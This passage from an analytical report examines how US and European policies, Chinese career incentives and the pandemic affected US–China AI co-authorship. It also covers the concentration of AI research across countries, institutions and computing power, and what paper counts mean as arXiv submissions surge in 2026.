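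Visa rules directly affect this movement. In May 2020, President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Such restrictions can at first increase the number of joint papers. If a Chinese student in Boston writes with a Boston professor, the paper counts as purely American, but if the student has to stay in Beijing and the two work together online, the same paper counts as joint. The restrictions reduce joint papers later, when the student has no former American colleagues to write with.

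### Investigations

From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese threats to national security that focused on technology and intellectual property. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also began investigating hundreds of scientists. Most of the cases involved money or other resources from China.

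Neither programme prohibited joint papers, but an investigation can still prevent them if researchers decide that a Chinese partner isn't worth the risk to their grants or jobs. This deterrent affects many more people than those under investigation, and it can continue after the programme ends.

The best evidence comes from Jia and colleagues' 2024 study of the NIH investigations, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared American life scientists who had previously worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, which suggests that the investigations had an effect, provided both groups had been on similar paths before then. US–China collaboration in the life sciences also declined markedly, and scientists said in interviews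 that they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

The comparison group is a strength because it helps account for the pandemic, which disrupted work with every foreign country. But the timing of the disruption varied by country, and China kept its borders closed for unusually long. The China Initiative and the trade war also began around 2018, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the NIH's actions from those of the wider deterioration in relations.

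These results may not carry over to AI. A biologist who loses NIH funding may have to close a laboratory, whereas AI researchers get money from other agencies and companies. They also rarely need to ship samples or share a laboratory. In Wagner's figures for 2018–2022, the international share of Chinese papers fell less in computer science than in most other fields, which suggests any effect on AI was smaller.

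Hostility can also reduce scientists' output even when no one brings a formal case against them. Flynn and colleagues estimate that growing anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by up to 6%, according to Fortune. The estimate covers papers of all kinds, so it doesn't measure the loss of joint papers.

American scientists are also less willing to support projects with China. Furnas, Jia and colleagues showed them research proposals that were identical except that the foreign partner was in either China or Germany. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that support was lower for the Chinese version in all four fields tested, including robotics. The gap existed even among Asian American scientists and those who had worked with Chinese colleagues.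 In a separate survey of 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28% unconditionally supported the project with China and 68% supported the one with Germany unconditionally.

Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and a reviewer with a real proposal would have more to go on than the partner's country. But scientists review one another's grant applications, so even a modest reluctance to support work with Chinese partners could shift American money to projects with European ones without any change in the rules.

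### Funding bans and blacklists

In 2026 the American government moved from investigating individual researchers towards prohibiting whole categories of collaboration. The main measures differ in whose money they cover and which partners they exclude:

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment (2011) | NASA funds for bilateral work with China | In force |
| Defence research provision | Pentagon funds for basic research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver | Extended for a year in the 2026 defence act |
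| National Science Foundation (NSF) policy | NSF funds for work with listed institutions or their employees | Announced in July 2026 for the fiscal year that began in October |
| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act | All federal research funds for work with listed institutions or people associated with them | Introduced in May 2026 and not passed by mid-October |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rule | All federal research funds for work with China | Still a proposal in December 2026 |

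The NSF is important to AI because it funds much of the computer science research at American universities. It used to weigh the risks and benefits of each collaboration, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). The new policy instead bans work with any institution on a US list of restricted parties. *Science* reported that these lists contain hundreds of leading universities and national laboratories, so the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*). The NSF planned to introduce the ban in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, according to North Dakota State University's *New Restrictions on collaborations with certain foreign entities coming in FY 2027* (2026).

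The policy also applies outside the funded project. Senior researchers may not hold a post at a listed institution or receive research support from one during their NSF award, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. This could reduce the number of joint papers even if no collaboration ends, because some counts include papers by a single author with posts in both countries.

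The SIRA Act would apply similar restrictions to every federal agency. Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version on 14 May 2026, and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, introduced the House version five days later. Both went to committees. The House text of the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) names co-authorship of scholarly publications as research collaboration, along with sharing data and jointly supervising students. It refers to 14 government lists and allows the government to add others.

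An agency could waive the ban case by case if it decided either that the waiver was necessary for national security, or that the work was essential for a clearly defined purpose and could not reasonably be achieved without the Chinese partner. It would then have 30 days to explain the decision to Congress. Few ordinary AI papers could qualify, since another co-author could usually have done the work, perhaps less well.

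The bill covers only activities that are part of a federally funded award. A company researcher without federal money could still write papers with a colleague at a listed university. In principle, a professor using private funds could too, but in practice the professor would have to show that no student or computer paid for by a federal grant had contributed to the paper. Many professors would presumably decline the project instead.

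The ban would cover papers that have both federal funding and a listed partner. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of US–China AI papers had federal funding and 60% had a listed partner, and the two were unrelated, the ban would cover 24% of them. The real percentages do not appear to have been published. Some collaborations would continue, but with the Chinese contributor thanked in the acknowledgements instead of named as an author.

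The SIRA Act is narrower than an earlier proposal, the SAFE Act, which would have prohibited collaboration with institutions in countries designated as foreign adversaries. Lawmakers dropped the SAFE Act in 2025 after nearly 800 scholars and several universities objected, according to Science and Technology Daily. The American Institute of Physics reports that Congress also removed from the 2026 defence act a House provision that would have stopped leaders of defence research projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years.

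The broadest measure is the rule proposed by the OMB, the White House budget office. It would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment from NASA to all federal agencies, and unlike the amendment it doesn't need Congress's approval. It would also give political appointees more power over grants. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's summary of *Washington Post* reporting, says that a temporary funding law delayed the rule from October to December. The rule had attracted nearly half a million comments, and the *Post* found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 were negative. People who oppose a rule are more likely to comment on it, so this isn't a measure of public opinion. The rule was still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026)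 described the objections to it.

The Pentagon has already acted on its rules, announcing in October 2026 that audits of major American universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). That count covers all fields, not only AI, and one collaboration can produce anything from no papers to dozens.

Blacklists can also affect publishing. In May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE also runs many computer science conferences. It reversed the decision within days, after Chinese researchers protested and the US government clarified its rules. Huawei employees could still submit papers throughout, so the ban's direct effect on co-authorship was probably negligible.

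### European rules

European restrictions have mostly applied to particular projects, partners or subjects. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, has excluded organisations based in China from its "innovation actions" since the 2023–2024 work programme. These projects test prototypes and bring products closer to the market, so they probably produce fewer papers than basic research. Most of the China–Europe papers that MERICS studied came from research groups without a formal partnership, and at least 40% had Chinese funding. Excluding Chinese organisations from some EU projects would leave much of this work unaffected.

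The EU's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. Under it, governments, funders and universities should assess the risks of foreign partnerships, but the decisions remain theirs. Some countries had already gone further, including the Netherlands with its 2021 national framework.

The United Kingdom requires postgraduate students from China and many other countries to get a security certificate before they can study certain sensitive technical subjects, and in 2021 it extended this requirement to researchers. A refusal keeps a potential co-author out of the country, and even a delay could make a post there less attractive.

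Such checks may have a larger effect at universities with little experience of China. A large university can employ specialists to vet a proposed partner, while a small one may find it easier to refuse the partnership. China–Europe papers could then become more concentrated in a few institutions even if the total hardly changed.

### Career incentives in China

In 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced a reform under which evaluators judge researchers by a few representative works instead of their total number of papers. AlShebli and colleagues list the reform among the policies that could hinder collaboration, because it encourages publication in Chinese journals and gives less weight to international ones. An American co-author is most useful to a Chinese team when the paper is in English and aimed at readers abroad.

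The reform may have affected AI less than other fields. It calls for about a third of a researcher's representative papers to appear in Chinese journals, but it still recognises papers at leading international conferences, where much of the best-known AI work appears. It could even encourage collaboration if researchers focus on a few ambitious papers and look for stronger partners. No study appears to have measured its effect on joint AI papers.

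International cooperation in science and technology has also become less prominent in China's five-year plans. The 2016–2020 plan had a separate programme for it, but the next two plans did not, according to a brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours less confrontation with China. The institute cautions that this does not mean cooperation has become unimportant, since it may have moved into other sections of the plans.

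### The dispute over restriction

Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* (November 2026) collects opposing expert views on the question behind these measures. The two sides disagree about the risks of collaboration and about how much the United States has to learn from China.

One argument for restricting collaboration is the lack of reciprocity. Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, told a meeting at the National Academies that there should be consequences when China doesn't share data, denies access to its facilities or conceals its scientists' true affiliations. She thinks many defenders of collaboration have a short-term interest in it, such as academics who gain funding or cheap labour for their laboratories. If individual researchers get the benefits while the whole country bears the risks, universities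 will collaborate more than is in the national interest.

Moolenaar, whose main concern is military, argues that taxpayers should not fund work on technologies with civilian and military uses if Chinese partners could turn it against the United States. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, from a July 2026 hearing, lists dozens of cases linked to the Department of Energy that involved Chinese supercomputers tied to nuclear weapons work.

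His committee has also published more than 700 pages of records from NSF investigations. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) says they document undisclosed posts and payments from Chinese institutions, in some cases over several years and several grants. The records are evidence that some researchers broke the rules and that universities didn't always notice. They are weaker evidence for a general ban, because they cover only cases that investigators had a reason to open and so can't show how common such behaviour is. Hiding a salary paid by a Chinese university is also quite different from openly writing a paper with a colleague there.

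Opponents of broad restrictions usually accept that some work is too sensitive to share, but object that a list of institutions covers too much. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, warned that overly broad legislation could discourage legitimate research and weaken America's ability to compete with China. Wagner called the SIRA Act "an attempt to intimidate universities" into dropping their Chinese partners. A university that is unsure what the rules cover has good reason to refuse even harmless projects, because it loses little by refusing and a mistake would put its federal funding at risk.

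They also think the United States now has more to lose. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told the *Washington Post* that some members of Congress still imagine a Cold War in which America is ahead in most areas of science. If China leads in a field, a ban on joint work cuts Americans off from better research. The Quincy Institute's earlier *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes how American policymakers once defended collaboration on similar grounds, because it exposed their own scientists to new problems, data and methods.

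In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) describes a competition between two research systems in which America's advantage has been its ability to attract talented foreigners and put them to work. He accepts that limiting access may weaken China, but thinks it also damages this advantage. The figures on scientists who move between countries support part of his case, since those who come to America bring their Chinese contacts with them. A supporter of restrictions would see those contacts as a way for knowledge to leave the country.

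Hardman points out that refusing to collaborate doesn't keep published papers and code from anyone. This weakens the security case for restricting collaboration on ordinary academic work, but also the claim that Americans would lose sight of Chinese research, since they could still read much of it. Beyond the published paper, co-authors gain unpublished data, practical know-how and early knowledge of what the other side is trying. Supporters of restriction want to protect these, while opponents want to keep access to them.

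Some experts want closer scrutiny without a general ban. Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution, in PolicyEd's *China & the US* (2024), warns that the Chinese government strategically exploits American openness, including by stealing intellectual property, but he prefers careful vetting of partners to broad restrictions. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes that scientists and security officials sort research into green, yellow and red categories by risk.

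Sorting by subject would protect harmless work at a listed university, which the current lists don't do. But it would be difficult in AI because many methods have no fixed use. Much of the field could end up in the yellow category, where someone still has to judge each project.

The Pentagon's audits support both sides. More than 80 collaborations continued until the Pentagon looked for them, which suggests that universities were not vetting partners to its standards. But the Pentagon ended them under its existing powers, without the SIRA Act.

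### How much of the slowdown comes from policy

The number of US–China AI papers has not clearly fallen, so the first thing to explain is why it stopped growing quickly around 2020. American investigations, the pandemic and China's own reforms all came within about two years. They should have affected the pairings differently:

| Explanation | What it would produce | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
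| The pandemic | A dip with all foreign partners, followed by a recovery | Across all fields, China's joint papers with the United Kingdom and Germany recovered, but those with the United States did not |
| China's growing self-sufficiency | A smaller share of Chinese papers with any foreign partner | Across all fields, the share fell while the number of international papers rose |
| American restrictions | US–China papers falling behind China–Europe papers | In AI, China–Europe papers were still increasing in 2022, when US–China papers had stopped |

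The comparison with Europe is the best evidence that American policy affected co-authorship in AI. The pandemic, China's research boom and its 2020 evaluation reform affected its work with both Europe and the United States, so they can't easily explain why only the work with the United States stalled. The decline in US–China papers across all fields also began in 2019, before the pandemic.

Comparing US–China with China–Europe co-authorship probably exaggerates the effect of American policy. If that policy leads a Chinese student to choose London over Boston, the United States may lose a joint paper with China and Europe may gain one. That would widen the gap between the two pairings by two papers, although the US–China total fell by only one. China–Europe work also started from a lower level and had more room to grow. And the count that shows the two pairings diverging uses a very broad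 definition of AI.

A fall in the percentage of China's papers with foreign co-authors is poor evidence of a policy effect because, as Wagner's totals show, growth in China's domestic output can lower the percentage by itself. *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*, in Times Higher Education, reports that only 20% of China's papers in 2023 had a foreign co-author, the lowest share in a decade. Science and Technology Daily cites a report in *Nature* that the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell by 6.4% (probably meaning percentage points) between 2017 and 2023, more than for any other country. The newspaper attributes the fall to the China Initiative, but the United States had the largest share to lose because it was China's largest partner.

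Part of China's apparently independent growth in AI research could be a response to American restrictions. A Chinese laboratory that expects to lose its American partners has a reason to train its own specialists, and once it has them, it may no longer need those partners. Lifting the restrictions might therefore not restore the earlier rate of collaboration.

American policy and the hostility around it probably slowed the growth of joint US–China AI papers, but no study reliably estimates by how much. The 2026 restrictions are too recent to explain any of the existing figures, because most papers published by then came from projects that began earlier.

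The NSF ban could allow a better test. It applies to researchers with NSF money but not to company researchers without federal grants, so analysts could compare how often each group co-authors papers with researchers at listed Chinese universities before and after it takes effect. Papers with European partners would show whether any change was specific to China.

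## Whether joint work spreads or concentrates AI research

Joint papers can narrow or widen the gap between research communities. Little-known researchers who write with famous ones may get noticed sooner, which helps their community catch up. But the famous researchers gain too, and those without famous co-authors may fall further behind both groups.

Economists call it a catch-up effect when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite tendency, which he called the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists receive more recognition than newcomers even when both make the same discovery at the same time. Mishra and Wang argue that a single process can produce both effects. This process is preferential attachment, in which most new links in a network go to members that already have many.

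Suppose a famous laboratory's papers receive 20 citations each and two newcomers' papers receive 2 each. Both newcomers write ten papers, but one writes three of them with the laboratory. If joint papers attract as many citations as the laboratory's other work, that newcomer receives 3 × 20 + 7 × 2 = 74 citations and the other receives 10 × 2 = 20. The joint work brings one newcomer closer to the laboratory but creates a large gap between two newcomers who would otherwise have been equal.

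The example assumes that the famous partner causes the extra citations. The citation premium of US–China papers fits this assumption but doesn't prove it.

### Rich and poor countries from the 1980s to the 2010s

Mishra and Wang sorted 218 countries and territories into four income groups, using the World Bank's categories for 2020. The 83 high-income ones accounted for 93.6% of AI output in the 1980s and 68.8% in the 2010s. Their share of citation impact, measured by saliency, fell less, from 97.0% to 80.9%. Subtracting the American and Chinese figures gives a rough picture of who gained:

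| Share of the world's AI research | Output, 1980s | Output, 2010s | Impact, 1980s | Impact, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.9% | 20.0% | 70.8% | 33.2% |
| Other high-income countries | 36.7% | 48.8% | 26.2% | 47.7% |
| China | 1.0% | 20.6% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| All other countries | 5.4% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 6.5% |

The rows for other high-income countries and for all other countries are remainders, which assume that the shares add up to 100%.

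China's gain in output equals about four-fifths of the high-income group's loss. In impact, however, high-income countries other than the United States had the largest gain, 21.5 percentage points compared with China's 11.9, so most of the catching up in AI impact happened among rich countries.

The remaining 134 countries roughly doubled their share of output and nearly tripled their share of impact. They gained on the rich countries in relative terms, but their combined output was still only about half of China's.

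Mishra and Wang reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they also compare the poorer groups with one another. Across all STEM fields, upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries published similar amounts in the 1980s. By the 2010s, the upper-middle-income group, which includes China, published almost five times as much. Over the same three decades, output grew about 30-fold in low-income countries and about sevenfold in high-income countries, but it grew fastest in middle-income countries. China alone accounted for more than half of the upper-middle-income group's output, so the group's success is weak evidence of how its other members did.

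Mishra and Wang think joint work explains much of this pattern. European researchers wrote with American ones as Europe caught up, and Chinese researchers later did the same, while poorer countries had no partnerships on that scale. But a government that invests heavily in research will get both more papers and more foreign partners, so the two could rise together without one causing the other.

US–China papers directly account for only a limited part of China's rise. In 2019, about 84% of China's AI papers had no American co-author, and the other 16% accounted for 35% of China's impact. If that 35% held throughout the 2010s, removing the joint papers would cut China's share of world impact from 12.6% to about 8%, still more than ten times its share in the 1980s. This calculation leaves out anything Chinese researchers learned from American partners and used in later papers, as well as the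 papers they would have written instead of the joint ones.

In computer science, more than half of the international papers involving the United States, China or Europe also had an author outside all three, judging by counts from Gómez-Espés and colleagues. Many of those authors were probably in rich countries such as Canada and Japan, so this is only weak evidence that joint work reaches poorer countries.

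### From 2000 to 2025

Hung follows AI publications up to 2025, using fractional counting and data from OpenAlex. The last row below is what remains after subtracting all the countries he covers:

| Share of the world's AI papers | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
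| EU27 | 29.5% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore | 23.1% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 12.9% | 11.4% |
| All other countries | 13.8% | 15.7% | 22.1% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The combined share of the United States and the EU27 fell from 57.1% to 24.4%. The total grew, so their number of papers could still have increased.

Much of China's fall between 2010 and 2015 is probably an artefact, because CNKI's Chinese-language papers nearly disappeared from OpenAlex between 2011 and 2016. The figures for 2000 and for the years since about 2016 are safer to compare.

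Countries outside Hung's list increased their share until about 2020, then lost almost 4 percentage points in five years, while China gained 15. Joint papers probably did not cause this reversal. In Wagner's totals for all fields, China's domestic papers grew much faster than its international ones. If AI followed the same pattern, the recent concentration comes mainly from China's domestic research.

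India is a partial exception to the idea that newcomers need to work with leading countries. Its share grew almost ninefold, although Gallo and colleagues found that its tie with the United States weakened relative to size between 2000 and 2021. But in Hung's 2025 comparison, India had about 13% of all papers and only about 8% of high-impact papers. Mishra and Wang call publishing more without a matching gain in recognition the output-impact trap, and they recommend joint work with leading countries as a way out. India's figures are consistent with that advice, but figures from one country aren't enough to test it.

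### The Herfindahl index

Hung measures concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to judge how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one country's share in percent. Two countries with 50% each give 50² + 50² = 5,000. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200. Squaring makes large shares count far more than small ones.

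Hung's main index covers 11 countries and the EU27, so it counts France, Germany and Spain twice, once individually and once within the EU. He also calculated a version without the three countries, which gives 2,578 for 2025. The same method can be applied to his figures for 2000, after rescaling the shares of the nine remaining units so that they add up to 100%:

| | Share, 2000 | Squared | Share, 2025 | Squared |
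|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU27 | 34.3% | 1,174 | 15.2% | 231 |
| United States | 32.0% | 1,023 | 14.7% | 217 |
| China | 5.7% | 32 | 44.0% | 1,939 |
| India | 1.3% | 2 | 12.1% | 146 |
| Five other countries, squared separately | 26.8% | 213 | 14.0% | 45 |
| **Index** | | **2,444** | | **2,578** |

The squares use unrounded shares. The index rose by only about 5% in 25 years, because one very large producer replaced two large ones.

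This stability depends on counting the EU as one unit. Splitting it into its 27 members would lower the index for 2000 to about 1,400 to 1,500, since no member had more than a small share, but would leave the index for 2025 just under 2,400. AI output therefore became much more concentrated among individual countries, but only slightly more concentrated when the EU is counted as one.

Hung's yearly index was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2024 and 2025. He checked for a trend with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of years and counts how often the later one has the higher value. He found no significant trend over the whole period, but from 2013 to 2025 the later year was higher in about 65 of the 78 pairs, and the index rose by about 63 points a year (p = 0.002). This p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the years as independent, while each year's shares closely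 resemble the previous year's.

### Do smaller producers grow faster?

The Herfindahl index can rise even while those lower in the ranking are catching up, so Hung also ran two tests that economists use to study whether poor countries' incomes approach those of rich ones.

Sigma-convergence means that the spread between countries shrinks. Hung measured the spread as the standard deviation of the logarithms of their shares, which makes a rise from 1% to 2% count as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. The spread fell from 0.99 in 2000 to 0.94 in 2015, then rose to 1.16 in 2025. Without the double counting of France, Germany and Spain, the spread in 2025 was slightly below its level in 2000. Both versions show the spread widening since the mid-2010s.

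Beta-convergence means that producers with small shares grow faster than those with large ones. Hung compared the size of each share with its percentage growth the following year, across 300 yearly changes. He found no relationship (a coefficient of 0.0007, with a p-value of 0.91), so a country's small share in one year didn't help predict whether it would rise in the next.

The United States and the EU27 each lost more than half of their share, whereas a strong Matthew effect between countries should have let these early leaders extend their lead. Hung therefore attributes the growing concentration to China's rise. His tests can't show what happened to the poorest countries, because he selected units that already published a lot of AI research.

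Countries may also build up advantages in particular subjects. Zhou and colleagues sorted AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and counted a country as specialised in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of the country's papers than of the world's. The United States specialised in a broad range of topics, while China was strongest in computer vision and older statistical methods, and Japan in robotics.

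Countries were more likely to start specialising in a topic if they already specialised in related ones, meaning topics that the same authors tend to write about. Papers close to a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be highly cited. A country with few strengths therefore has fewer topics it can easily move into. A foreign partner could supply the missing expertise, which would make joint work especially useful to newcomers. Researchers could test this by checking whether countries enter topics far from their strengths more often after writing joint papers on them.

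### How full counting inflates the leaders' shares

Joint work can make research look more concentrated even when nothing has changed for countries outside the partnership. Suppose the world publishes 100 AI papers. At first, researchers in the United States write 30, researchers in China write another 30, and the rest of the world writes 40. Later the total is the same, but 20 of the 60 American and Chinese papers are joint:

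| Credit | Before | Fractional counting, after | Full counting, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| China | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Rest of the world | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 120 |

Full counting adds ten papers to each leader's total. If an analyst then divides by the new total of 120, the rest of the world's share appears to drop from 40% to 33%, although it published as many papers as before. The Herfindahl index needs shares that add up to 100%, so fractional counting suits it better.

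The effect is larger for countries that collaborate more. In Mishra and Wang's data for 2019, up to about a quarter of American AI papers had a Chinese or European co-author. Giving each region half the credit for those papers would have lowered the American total by up to 13%, and doing the same for US–China papers would have lowered China's total by about 8%.

How joint papers are counted affects a widely repeated claim about Chinese research. Ellis summarises findings that China's AI output in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU27 combined, and that China received more than 40% of the world's citation attention. The summary doesn't state how the analysis divided credit for joint papers. If it added together full counts for the US, the UK and the EU27, papers with both American and British authors would appear twice in the Western total, and China would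 actually be ahead. Counting each Western paper once would avoid this problem. The Times Higher Education headline *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) overstates the finding, which the article itself reports as a match.

Hung's fractional figures put China ahead, with 35.9% in 2025 against 27.2% for the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU27 together. A much broader definition of AI gives China a smaller share. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports 273,900 Chinese publications, or 29% of the world total. The Chinese count alone is more than four times the roughly 60,000 publications Digital Science counted worldwide for the same year. The size of China's lead is therefore much less certain than its first place.

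China's 40% share of citation attention is harder to interpret. A highly cited US–China paper could raise that share under full counting even if most of its authors worked in the United States. Citations from China's own large research community would raise it too.

### Universities, companies and computing power

Research can become concentrated in one country while spreading among that country's institutions. Digital Science found that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, and described research in the West as more clustered.

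Joint work can also make institutions look more unequal than they are. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines papers on bias in AI and measures inequality between institutions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all have equal shares and close to 1 if one has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.59 when every author's institution was counted, but 0.39 when only the first author's was. Google and Tsinghua University ranked highest when all authors were counted. Companies took part in many collaborations, but universities more often led the work. This is a small subfield, and the two coefficients cover different sets of institutions (703 and 369), so the gap may not be as large in AI as a whole.

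Patents show a sharper difference between regions. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China’s critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) looks for patents in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing that had no similar predecessor and at least five later imitators. In the United States, large technology companies dominated these patents. In China, the patents came from more than 15 sectors, including insurance and consumer goods, while Europe relied more on public research centres.

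Bruegel also measured how long similar patents took to appear elsewhere. Chinese inventors followed new American or European AI patents in about six months, while inventors in the EU took 18 to 24 months to follow American or Chinese ones. Some similar patents may be independent inventions, but the timing suggests that ideas can move between the United States and China without joint papers, and that Europe's slower uptake has causes other than a lack of co-authors.

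Computing power is far more concentrated than papers are, and it is concentrated in the United States rather than China. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) cites estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15%. In Hung's data for that year, the United States had 12% of AI papers and China 36%. Companies' AI supercomputers had also outgrown those of universities and governments.

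These figures can differ so much because most AI papers don't need a supercomputer. Bianchini and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of more than five million AI publications and found that in 2024 only about 1% mentioned one. The search missed roughly a third of the users in two test cases and excluded cloud services, so the share of papers that rely on large computers is higher, but probably still small.

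That small group may matter more than its size suggests. In the study's statistical model, a paper that used neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with 16% for a paper that used both. Countries with more computing power also produced more papers that were both novel and highly cited. These results don't prove that supercomputers led to the breakthroughs, because well-funded institutions may get access to them first.

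The Matthew effect appears stronger in computing than in publishing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power lets a company train better models, the models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more computing power. University researchers can still study small models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to reproduce or check claims about the most advanced systems. A joint paper with a company can give them temporary access to its computers, but no control over which questions the company studies.

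### What a paper count measures in 2026

Leading AI companies now don't release some of their strongest models. Outside researchers can't study those models directly, and the methods behind them may never appear in a paper. A country could therefore lose publication share while its companies produce more knowledge than before. This makes the fall in the American share since 2020 hard to interpret.

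AI tools have made papers easier to produce. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

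闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. The server's staff complained of "thin papers" with little content and "salami papers", which split one study into several publications. These complaints don't show how much of the growth came from weak papers, since the same tools also help researchers finish good ones faster.

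Splitting one study into several papers can change how much collaboration there appears to be, as well as total output. Suppose 16 of a country's 100 AI papers are joint. If its researchers split each of the other 84 in two, the joint share falls from 16% to less than 9%, even though they collaborate as much as before. If joint teams do the splitting instead, the share rises. Splitting also distorts comparisons between countries if researchers in one country adopt the tools sooner or face more pressure to publish.

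Avasthi (2026) objects that the new limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. Because the limit applies to each submitter, a large international team could presumably split its submissions among several members, while a researcher working alone could not. Joint papers might then become a larger share of new preprints even if collaboration did not increase.
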